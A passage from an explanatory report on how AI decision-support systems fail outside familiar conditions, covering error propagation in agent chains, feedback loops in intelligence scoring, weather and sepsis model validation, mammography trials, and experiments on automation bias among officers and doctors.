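Another language model rated how certain each text sounded. Its ratings were closer to the average human rating than a typical person's were, but people disagreed a lot, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact percentages. Journalists and press officers inflate claims in much the same way, and Belem and colleagues cite estimates that media reports exaggerate about 30% of scientific findings.

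*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese health videos tended to drop conversational hedges more than formal ones, though the effect depended on how the software received the text. If this also applies to military reports, a summary would be more likely to drop the "I think" from a soldier's "I think it was a truck" than to drop an analyst's "assessed with moderate confidence".

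*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how uncertainty can get lost when several AI agents work in sequence. An agent may be unsure which document to trust, but it usually passes on only the text it writes, so the next agent receives a fluent statement with no sign of the doubt.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) tracks false facts through such a chain. One agent extracted figures from company accounts, a second did calculations with them, a third wrote a report and a fourth edited it. The researchers planted 346 false figures in the first agent's output. In one example, a false cost of $71.2 billion becomes "an 8.3% increase", then a sentence about supply-chain problems, and finally part of a report that the editing agent approves. A language model acting as auditor, without access to the accounts, caught 72% of the false figures at the first stage and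 51% at the last.

Part of this drop may be harmless, because some false figures disappeared from the text. In a separate run without checks, about 61% of the false figures were still there at the end. Checks after every agent cut this to 16%, while a single check at the end left 58%. This comparison exaggerates the value of checking early, because the final check could detect errors but not correct them. The checks also compared the figures with known right answers, which an intelligence staff seldom has. Still, it is easier to compare a figure with its source than to find the figure behind a finished sentence, so it makes sense to check facts before an agent builds on them.

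### When outputs return as inputs

People or programs can later mistake a system's output for new evidence. Suppose staff enter the 484 flagged sites in a database of suspected military sites. A second program then treats one of these entries as a new report that is independent of the first detector and equally reliable. Bayes' rule raises the estimated chance that the site is military from 39% to 95%, although nobody has learned anything new.

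The 95% figure would be correct if a second sensor had found the site independently, because that sensor would flag about 180 of the 190 military sites and only about nine of the 294 civilian ones. The mistake is counting one flag twice, which is hard to spot if the database does not record where each entry came from. A false AI search result can cause the same problem once someone copies it into an official document, as happened in a police case.

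A past decision can also become evidence for a new one. If an army strikes a house by mistake and records it as an enemy base, software may give a higher score to the people who used to phone or visit the house. In a benefits office, an earlier fraud flag may raise a claimant's next risk score even if the caseworker found no fraud.

Retraining can make the errors permanent. If developers train a new model on the 484 flagged sites as if all were military, 61% of its training examples will be mislabeled. The model could then score 100% on a test against the same list by reproducing those labels, including the wrong ones.

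The NSA project had some of these features. To get more training examples, the agency took phone numbers from its own earlier reports containing the word "courier" and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these examples reduced the measured false-positive rate from 0.18% to 0.008%. The agency also noted that it was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones, when chance alone would have produced fewer than one. In its slides, the agency took this as a sign that the project was "on the right track".

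The overlap is some evidence that the software found people of interest to the agency. But if analysts had chosen those people because of similar travel patterns, the software was partly reproducing the analysts' suspicions. Evidence of another kind, such as a captured message or the testimony of someone who knew the courier, would have been a better test.

### Misreading correct data

People sometimes draw the wrong conclusion even when the data are correct and the software works as intended. One common mistake is to read a ranking as a probability. If software ranks 10,000 benefit claims by fraud risk and none is fraudulent, a caseworker will still receive a list of the ten "riskiest" claims.

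People can make the same mistake with scores. In the Airwars story, software scores people from one to ten on how likely they are to belong to the enemy force and classes anyone with seven or more as a member. Christo scores seven. This means a 70% chance of membership only if the score is well calibrated, and a score calibrated in one town can overstate the likelihood in another where fewer people belong to the force. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, which includes Christo's social media contacts and his calls to enemy soldiers. The story illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it happens.

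Another mistake is to treat a correlation as proof of intent. Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the NSA software gave its highest score to one that probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The agency's slide labelled him a member of Al Qaeda and gave his terrorist watch list number. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other Al Qaeda leaders as a reporter, according to The Intercept (2015). He denied being a member, and The Intercept described the basis for the label as unclear. The press-freedom group CPJ (2015) objected to using legitimate newsgathering as evidence of terrorism.

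Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, report that some experts think the software made a serious error, while others say it worked as designed. Whether it failed depends on what it was meant to do. A journalist who regularly meets Al Qaeda's leaders may well travel and use a phone much as a courier does, so the software was reasonably good at finding people with that pattern. But the pattern could not show why he made those journeys, and it was no basis for calling him a member of Al Qaeda.

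The slides do not show whether the score led to the watch-list entry or whether officials had already listed Zaidan for other reasons. If the listing came first, the score could have seemed to confirm what the agency already believed. The same slide also included the innocent explanation that he worked for Al Jazeera.

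## Tests of models outside the conditions they were built for

A model's test score measures only how well it does on the test data. Researchers can test the model again on data from somewhere else, as hospitals have done with software that predicts sepsis. They can also leave one kind of case out of the training data and then test the model on that kind. This second method gives a clearer result, because the researchers know what the model is missing and can keep everything else the same.

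### A weather model without strong storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested FourCastNet outside the conditions it was built for in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* FourCastNet is an AI model that takes the state of the world's atmosphere and predicts later states in successive six-hour steps. It was trained on weather data from 1979 to 2015.

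The researchers made five training sets. One was complete, and another left out every sample in which air pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (the lower the pressure, the stronger the storm). This removed roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data. Because a model might do worse just from having less data, the researchers made a control set by removing the same amount of data at random but keeping the strong storms. The remaining two sets lacked strong storms only in the Western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. The team trained five models on each set, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

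In these data, a Category 5 storm has a pressure below 970 hPa. The models trained on complete data and the control models forecast the storms' growth fairly well, though slightly too weakly. The models trained without strong storms forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. When started from a storm stronger than any in their tropical training data, they forecast that it would weaken. Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles an hour in a day in 2023, but every forecast from these models had Lee weakening at first and then, over five days, reaching at most a moderate Category 3.

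The models trained without strong storms gave no sign of trouble in their output. They did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and even the tracks of Category 5 storms. An organisation that accepted such a model based on its average score would discover the fault only when a very strong storm arrived.

The models trained without strong storms from one ocean did much better. They forecast strengthening for every test storm in that ocean, and the models trained without strong Pacific storms matched those trained on the complete data in three of 13 Pacific cases. The models could therefore apply what they had learned in one basin to another, which surprised the researchers because the inputs implicitly contain the location.

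However, all the training sets still contained mid-latitude winter storms with pressures as low as those of a Category 5 cyclone, and these did not help. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from condensing water vapour, while the winter storms draw theirs from the contrast between warm and cold air. The storms in the training data had to work the same way as tropical cyclones to be useful, and similar pressure was not enough.

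A real storm fits the same pattern. In April 2024 the area around Dubai had 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, while the maximum for the area in the training data was 33. Two of three AI models forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) conclude that these models had learned from similar and equally heavy storms elsewhere, and found no evidence that they had extrapolated from lighter rain in Dubai. The evidence is less direct than in the cyclone experiment because these larger models were not retrained from scratch without the similar storms, which would have cost too much.

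### Do newer weather models have the same limit?

FourCastNet is old by the field's standards, and researchers disagree about its successors. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested several AI models on days when a place broke its own record for heat, cold or wind. These included about 163,000 heat records in 2020, counting each grid point and time separately. Most of the AI models predicted ordinary temperatures more accurately than the European weather centre's physics-based model, but the physics-based model was more accurate on records at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft ceiling.

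In October 2026 two other teams argued that the type of forecast explains much of this result. The AI models in that study give a single forecast and are trained to minimize the average squared error. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38°C or 42°C. The forecast that does this is 40°C, so the model will not predict the 42°C record even though it has a 50% chance of happening. Newer AI models produce a set of possible forecasts, some of which can break the record.

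The ranking changes with these newer models. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, found that 39–45% of the heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based set, while 9–17% were hotter than every forecast from Google's WeatherNext 2. A routine statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to 9–16%, but the AI model still gave better probabilities for extreme heat. It was also well calibrated for extreme heat, meaning that about as many records occurred as it had forecast.

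In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) defined records from a longer history and tested thresholds far beyond them. The AI models kept their lead for heat and cold, but their lead for wind shrank as the records became more extreme. The ranking of the older single-answer models could also reverse when the researchers changed the dataset they treated as the truth.

Zhang and colleagues tried to guard against a biased choice of cases by also selecting days on which the forecast itself broke a record, and the physics model still performed better. But that check does not remove the difference between an average and a set of possibilities, so the two October studies are more convincing on how current systems should be judged.

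These studies do not overturn the cyclone experiment, however, because they all count local records, and heat that is unprecedented in one town may be normal a few hundred kilometres away. The models may be transferring what they learned from other places, as with Dubai's rain. Local records cannot show whether the models can forecast an event stronger than any of its kind in the training data from anywhere in the world.

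*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared a Google DeepMind model with the European set of physics-based forecasts on 41 cyclones from 2025. The AI model forecast location more accurately for about 90% of the storms but still underestimated peak winds. One likely reason is that the global weather data used to train it also understate those winds.

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepMind's remedy, which was to train on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones along with the global data. The cyclone database is about 10 megabytes, while the global data is about 20 terabytes. In tests on storms from 2023 to 2025, the resulting model's forecasts of track and intensity were as accurate as those that leading operational models issued a day or more later. The developers could do this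 because they knew what was missing and because decades of cyclone records already existed.

### A sepsis alarm in other hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model in 2021. NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, gives the main figures. The researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, and 2,552 of the stays involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of these, or 67%, although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Of the roughly 6,900 stays with an alert, 843 involved sepsis, or about one in eight, compared with about one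 in 15 of all stays, so doctors learned rather little from an alert.

The dispute that followed was partly about what counts as sepsis. Epic had defined it by billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and of little use to hospitals or patients.

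*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes a later finding that the model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases when it could use data from the whole stay. The figure fell to 63% with only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors often place because they already suspect an infection, so the model was largely detecting the doctors' suspicion. It would have had this fault at any hospital. The model scored well at recognising patients whom staff were already treating, but hospitals bought it to warn staff early.

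The accuracy of sepsis models also varied with where they were used. Researchers often measure such models by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Coin tossing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of Epic's first model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction models in general performed worse and less consistently in outside tests than in the company's own.

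Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems while the old version ran silently in the background. The new version performed better in all four systems, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The table gives results at a setting that catches 60% of sepsis cases.

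| Health system | AUROC | Risk score needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The scores in the middle column show that a hospital can miss cases by copying another hospital's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, possibly far fewer. Most alerts are still false, largely because sepsis is rare. Unless the software suppressed repeat alerts, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours.

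The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left such cases out. These cases made up 30% of visits with sepsis at Michigan. All four systems had first trained the model on their own patients, so the study cannot show how the model performs in a hospital that skips this step.

Performance also varies between settings within a hospital. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals. Clinicians did not see the scores, so alerts could not distort the results by influencing treatment. For sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Intensive care patients are very ill in many ways at once, which probably makes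 sepsis harder to distinguish.

The same set of visits included 5,832 sepsis cases by one standard definition and 2,366 by another. A hospital therefore has to decide which patients it wants to find before it can count those the model misses.

The revision shows that outside criticism can lead to a better product, and that local training and testing are worthwhile. But in August 2025, according to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old version, while 95 used the new one for live predictions. Neither study measured whether the new alerts save lives. Deaths from sepsis did fall in a prospective study, at several sites, of TREWS, a rival system that Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive care doctors.

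### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI on the work it was meant to do. It randomly assigned women in the national screening programme to standard reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram, or to reading with AI support. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the software sent high-risk images to two radiologists and the rest to one, and also gave the radiologists advice.

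*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports the interim results for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the standard group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, reports stronger results from later in the trial. Detection was 29% higher with AI, at 6.4 per 1,000 compared with 5.0, and the radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. Most of the additional cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

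Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. A better check is to count the cancers that appear between screening rounds, which screening may have missed. There were 12% fewer of these with AI. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial met its aim of ruling out a worse result with AI.

MASAI tested the software inside its suitable domain, where conditions are favourable. The images are standardised, the question is narrow, and most errors become apparent within a few years. A radiologist still read every image, so a mistakenly low score meant one reader instead of two. The software would need another test before a clinic used it to clear patients without a radiologist reading their images.

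Models also need retesting after an update. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, compared two versions of a mammography model. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share stayed at about 45% for cancers that appeared between screenings. A hospital that looked only at the first figure would wrongly expect an improvement in the cases that matter most.

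### Tanks in snow

There is much less public evidence on military image recognition. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) says that in 2024 Maven's algorithms could reportedly identify a tank correctly about 60% of the time in good weather and only 30% in snow. Critics of military AI can fairly cite these figures as a warning, but the figures are second-hand and more than two years old, and Maven's software has changed since. The Brennan Center does not give the number of images, the type of camera or the rate of false positives.

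The fall in performance could also have more than one cause. The training data may have had too few winter scenes, in which case adding more would help. Or the snow may have hidden the tanks, in which case a trained analyst would also do worse and retraining could not recover what the camera had not recorded. To distinguish these causes, testers would need to show the same winter images to human analysts and to models trained with and without snowy scenes, much as Sun and colleagues did with storms.

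If the figures mean that Maven missed the other tanks, then out of 100 tanks in view it would mark 60 on a clear day and 30 in snow. The map would look just as tidy in both cases, and a commander could take the emptier one to mean that the enemy had left. Displaying the expected miss rate for the current weather would reduce this danger, if someone had measured it. If Maven instead labelled tanks as something else, such as trucks or buildings, the map would be crowded with wrong symbols and an analyst would be more likely to notice the errors.

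A 60% detector could still help analysts choose which video to watch first, but it is unfit for declaring an area clear.

### Confidence and consistency in language models

Researchers could list the storms in FourCastNet's training data. They can rarely list what a large language model was trained on, and users bring it tasks that no developer has thought of. Testers therefore often check whether the model expresses less confidence when its answers get worse.

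In early 2025 the answer was mostly no. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) put 2,500 extremely difficult academic questions to the leading models of the time. They got few right, and tended to give wrong answers with high confidence instead of admitting doubt. To measure this, testers can sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = √( sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × (confidence − accuracy)² )

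A model that stated 90% confidence every time and was right 15% of the time would have an error of 75 percentage points. Every model in the test had an error above 70 percentage points.

Errors of this size make it hard for a model to abstain (decline to answer) when it should. Suppose a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, and abstaining does neither. Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above c / (c + 1), which is 89% when c = 8. The model in the example would answer every question because its stated confidence is 90%. In 100 questions it would give 15 right answers and 85 wrong ones, for a total score of 15 − (8 × 85) = −665, compared with zero if it had abstained every time.

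These results are now out of date, and they came from questions chosen for their difficulty, which even a cautious expert might get wrong. They don't show how the same models behaved on routine work.

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by researchers at Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions form 136 families of four closely related versions. Given several tries, the models could solve nearly all of the questions, but they were far from consistent when the researchers repeated a question or changed it slightly.

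Some of this is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time on each of four unrelated questions will get all four right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Still, a person who can count the objects in one picture can usually count them in a slightly different one, and users will tend to assume the same of a model.

The test is good evidence of how much large general models have improved. Their main weakness on elementary tasks is inconsistency, and the problem is concentrated in basic visual perception, where giving them more time to reason helped only a little. This is a reason to be cautious about using a general model to interpret drone or satellite images, even one that writes excellent summaries of written reports.

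Trial runs of such broad models are also less informative than they seem. An officer who tries a question once and gets a good answer has seen only one success, and the next officer may word the question differently. Before relying on a model for a new task, any office can easily ask it several versions of a question. If the answers disagree, at least one of them is wrong and a person should look into it. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answers are right, since the model may be making the same mistake every time.

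## Experiments on people who receive machine advice

When a system works badly outside its suitable domain, the person who approves its output is supposed to catch the mistakes. Experimenters can test whether people do this by deliberately giving them wrong advice on questions with known answers. In these experiments, people accepted a good deal of wrong advice and also ignored advice that would have helped them. The rates of both errors varied widely, partly because some advice is much easier to check.

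### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the US, China, Russia and France. Participants compared an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They began with five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In the next ten rounds, part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

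After most answers, participants received advice labeled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether the adviser was described as having completed extensive testing and training or as still going through it.

Participants changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. They followed a fully trained human more often than a fully trained AI, but they followed an AI still in training more often than a human at the same stage. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may see even an unfinished algorithm as less prone to mistakes than a human novice.

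The curve in the title relates this behaviour to people's background in AI. The researchers measured background by a short quiz, how much people had heard about AI, and whether they had used it or written code. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% among people with the least background, 25% among those with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. The proposed explanation is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. On this account, complete beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and people who know more are aware of its limits.

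The curve is weaker evidence about automation bias than its name suggests, because it counts every change of answer, including those from wrong to right. The fall to 16% could mean that knowledgeable people judged the advice better or only that they were more stubborn. Results from participants who had done badly in practice give some support to better judgement. When the algorithm corrected a wrong answer, accuracy was nearly 70% among those with more background in AI and about 50% among those with less. But three-quarters of all participants scored below about 0.31 on a background scale from 0 to 1, so the upper end of the curve depends on relatively few people.

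Many participants also found the task very hard. On average, they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right (53%), when guessing would give 50%. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser with extensive training, even if the advice turns out to be wrong.

### West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains future US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only for AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

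| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Average practice score | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to the AI's right answer | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice, in wrong-advice rounds only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The rates of 3.9% and 9.0% understate how common automation bias was. The 516 and 1,592 rounds they are based on appear to include all the easier rounds with AI advice, even those where the advice was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. About half the rounds would have had wrong advice. Counting only that half gives rates of 7.8% for the cadets (20 errors in 258 rounds) and 18.0% for the public (143 in 796). These are close to the 8.3% and 18.2% that the researchers estimated from wrong-advice rounds alone, after adjusting for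 differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

Some participants had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI recommended it, so they could not switch to it. If first answers were right as often as in the practice rounds, the cadets gave up a right answer about 11% of the time when the AI contradicted it, and members of the public did so about 35% of the time. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

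The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. If about 258 of the cadets' rounds had correct advice, 229 rejections would mean that cadets rejected correct advice almost nine times in ten. Many of them had probably already chosen the right answer and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, but these counts do not establish that. The researchers do acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI.

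Aversion to machine advice can still be dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from the ship's own system.

### Did training protect the cadets?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets better judges of the advice, though they say they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft and so needed the advice less.

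The cadets still made fewer errors after the researchers accounted for practice scores, and those scores did not predict who followed wrong advice. However, five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. In the full survey, people with a perfect practice score changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for people who got every practice round wrong. Skill therefore probably explains part of the difference in errors.

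The same analysis gives little evidence that knowing about AI protected the cadets from errors. They had a much stronger background in AI than the public sample, but background did not predict errors once the researchers controlled for which group a person was in.

Timing is another possible explanation. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after chatbots had come into wide use. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology and that most people were still beginners with AI in 2025. This is a good answer about skill but not about trust, since three years of seeing chatbots make mistakes could make anyone more careful. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public sample agreed. Surveying a new public sample now would help separate the effects of training and time.

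The cadets may also have been harder to sway in general. They changed 14% of their answers after advice, compared with 23% for the public, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The best sign of the cadets' good judgement is that they followed extensively tested advisers nearly twice as often as advisers still in testing, while the young public sample hardly distinguished between the two.

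The study is good evidence that future officers can reject most wrong advice on a simple task they can check. It is much weaker evidence that training is the reason. An academy could test this by randomly assigning some cadets to take an AI course before the experiment and others to take it afterwards.

### Officers who judge strikes and weapons

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a task much closer to real targeting. According to its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, the researchers built a replica of a military targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found algorithm aversion, especially when a strike was likely to cause heavy collateral damage.

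Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision support system. The team found no evidence of automation bias, and Shereshevsky criticises legal scholars for assuming without evidence that people will rubber-stamp a machine's targets.

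That criticism is fair, but a preference for human sources does not show that people catch a machine's errors. If officers approved 70% of the targets that human analysts proposed and 60% of those that software proposed, they would be more reluctant to trust the software but could still approve most of its false targets. To find out, researchers would need to include targets they know to be false and count how many the officers approve. People may also take more care in a study than in a long war, and press reports from Gaza describe much less scrutiny, with very short review times.

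Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied what makes senior US officers trust military AI. In October 2023, officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges read short descriptions of a new AI technology used in a war with a powerful adversary. The descriptions varied at random in nine features, including the technology's precision, its purpose and the number of civilian deaths. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled from 0 to 1.

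Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and the AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths affected trust most, and it fell to 0.47 when they were highest. The officers also trusted AI more when it was subject to international regulation, but knowing that China or Russia had adopted the technology made no clear difference.

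These answers suggest that senior officers do not trust AI automatically. They don't show what the officers would do if a system in actual use gave them a wrong recommendation and nobody had labelled it as moderately precise. Also, the technologies described were for the battlefield, although Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions.

Lushenko repeated the survey with nearly 500 officer cadets at universities across the US. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko reports that these cadets trusted AI more than the nearly 100 senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. The West Point cadets were more careful than young members of the public, but cadets may still be less careful than the officers who will command them.

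### Doctors who receive wrong diagnoses

Medical experiments test advice on the kind of work participants do every day. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers gave one group suggestions without errors and planted clinically important mistakes in some of the other group's suggestions.

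About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the mistakes scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Their 20-hour course was not enough to protect them. The trial cannot show whether the course helped at all, because it had no group of untrained doctors.

A study of mammograms found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate on a standard scale how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists also saw ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. These ratings were right for the first ten images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggested rating was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

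These figures probably overstate what would happen in a clinic, where users might soon stop trusting a tool that was wrong about 12 of 40 images. The scale also has several steps, and a radiologist who is unsure between two of them is easier to sway than someone looking at an aircraft that plainly has the wrong tail.

Wrong advice has to be weighed against the benefit of right advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals. Right advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. The overall result depends on how often the advice is right:

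accuracy with advice = (a × r) + ((1 − a) × w)

Here a is the share of advice that is right, r is how often people decide correctly when it is right, and w is how often they decide correctly when it is wrong. Suppose doctors are right 70% of the time on their own, 80% with right advice and 20% with wrong advice. If the software is right 95% of the time, doctors using it are right 77% of the time, which is better than they do alone. If it is right only 75% of the time at another hospital, they fall to 65%, which is worse than they do alone. With these numbers, the software helps only if it is right more than 83% of the time.

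Less experienced staff often stand to be affected most by advice, whether it is good or bad. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that language models' suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the gain, and adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

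Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that outperforms them. In a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 US doctors worked through cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have rejected good suggestions, but others may not have known how to ask for them, so the trial does not measure algorithm aversion alone.

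The trial used GPT-4, which is now an old model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites newer work suggesting that doctors may benefit more if they receive AI training or if the model is part of a structured workflow.

### Why better software may get less scrutiny

People may check a system less carefully when it is usually right. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This makes sense, because someone who finds no mistakes in a hundred answers will start to think checking is a waste of time.

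A more accurate system can still reduce overall errors, but the reduction may be much smaller than the improvement in accuracy suggests. Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases and reviewers catch 60 of them, leaving 40 wrong decisions. A new version makes only 50 mistakes, but the reviewers now trust it and catch only ten, so there are still 40 wrong decisions.

The danger is greater if the organisation then uses the new version outside its suitable domain. If it makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases there and the reviewers still catch only a fifth, 80 mistakes get through, twice as many as with the old version in its usual setting. These invented numbers illustrate why a good record on familiar cases can leave people badly prepared for unfamiliar ones.

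One remedy is to tell users which answers need checking. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious mistakes in the advice for three of the cases. Some doctors also saw a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on medical tests and a rating for each case, shown as a number and a traffic light, that averaged the judgements of three other language models. These doctors scored significantly higher than those who saw only the advice.

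This is encouraging, but the traffic light may work less well in practice than it did on mistakes the researchers had planted. Other models were unlikely to repeat a planted mistake. Models do share many of their natural errors, and when they do, the light could turn green for a wrong diagnosis. The trial also tested the two signals together, so it cannot show which of them helped.

### Do explanations help?

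In the Israeli experiments, once people received more detailed information, they approved strikes based on AI about as readily as strikes based on human intelligence. The researchers interpret this as reduced algorithm aversion and a sign of more thoughtful evaluation. Approving AI-based strikes more readily could be an improvement if the software's targets were good, but would otherwise lead to more wrongful strikes.

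*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias in medicine and sometimes make people trust wrong advice more. This is compatible with the Israeli result, because in both cases an explanation makes people more willing to accept the machine's advice. A useful explanation should make people accept more right advice and less wrong advice, and researchers can tell whether it does only by measuring the two separately.

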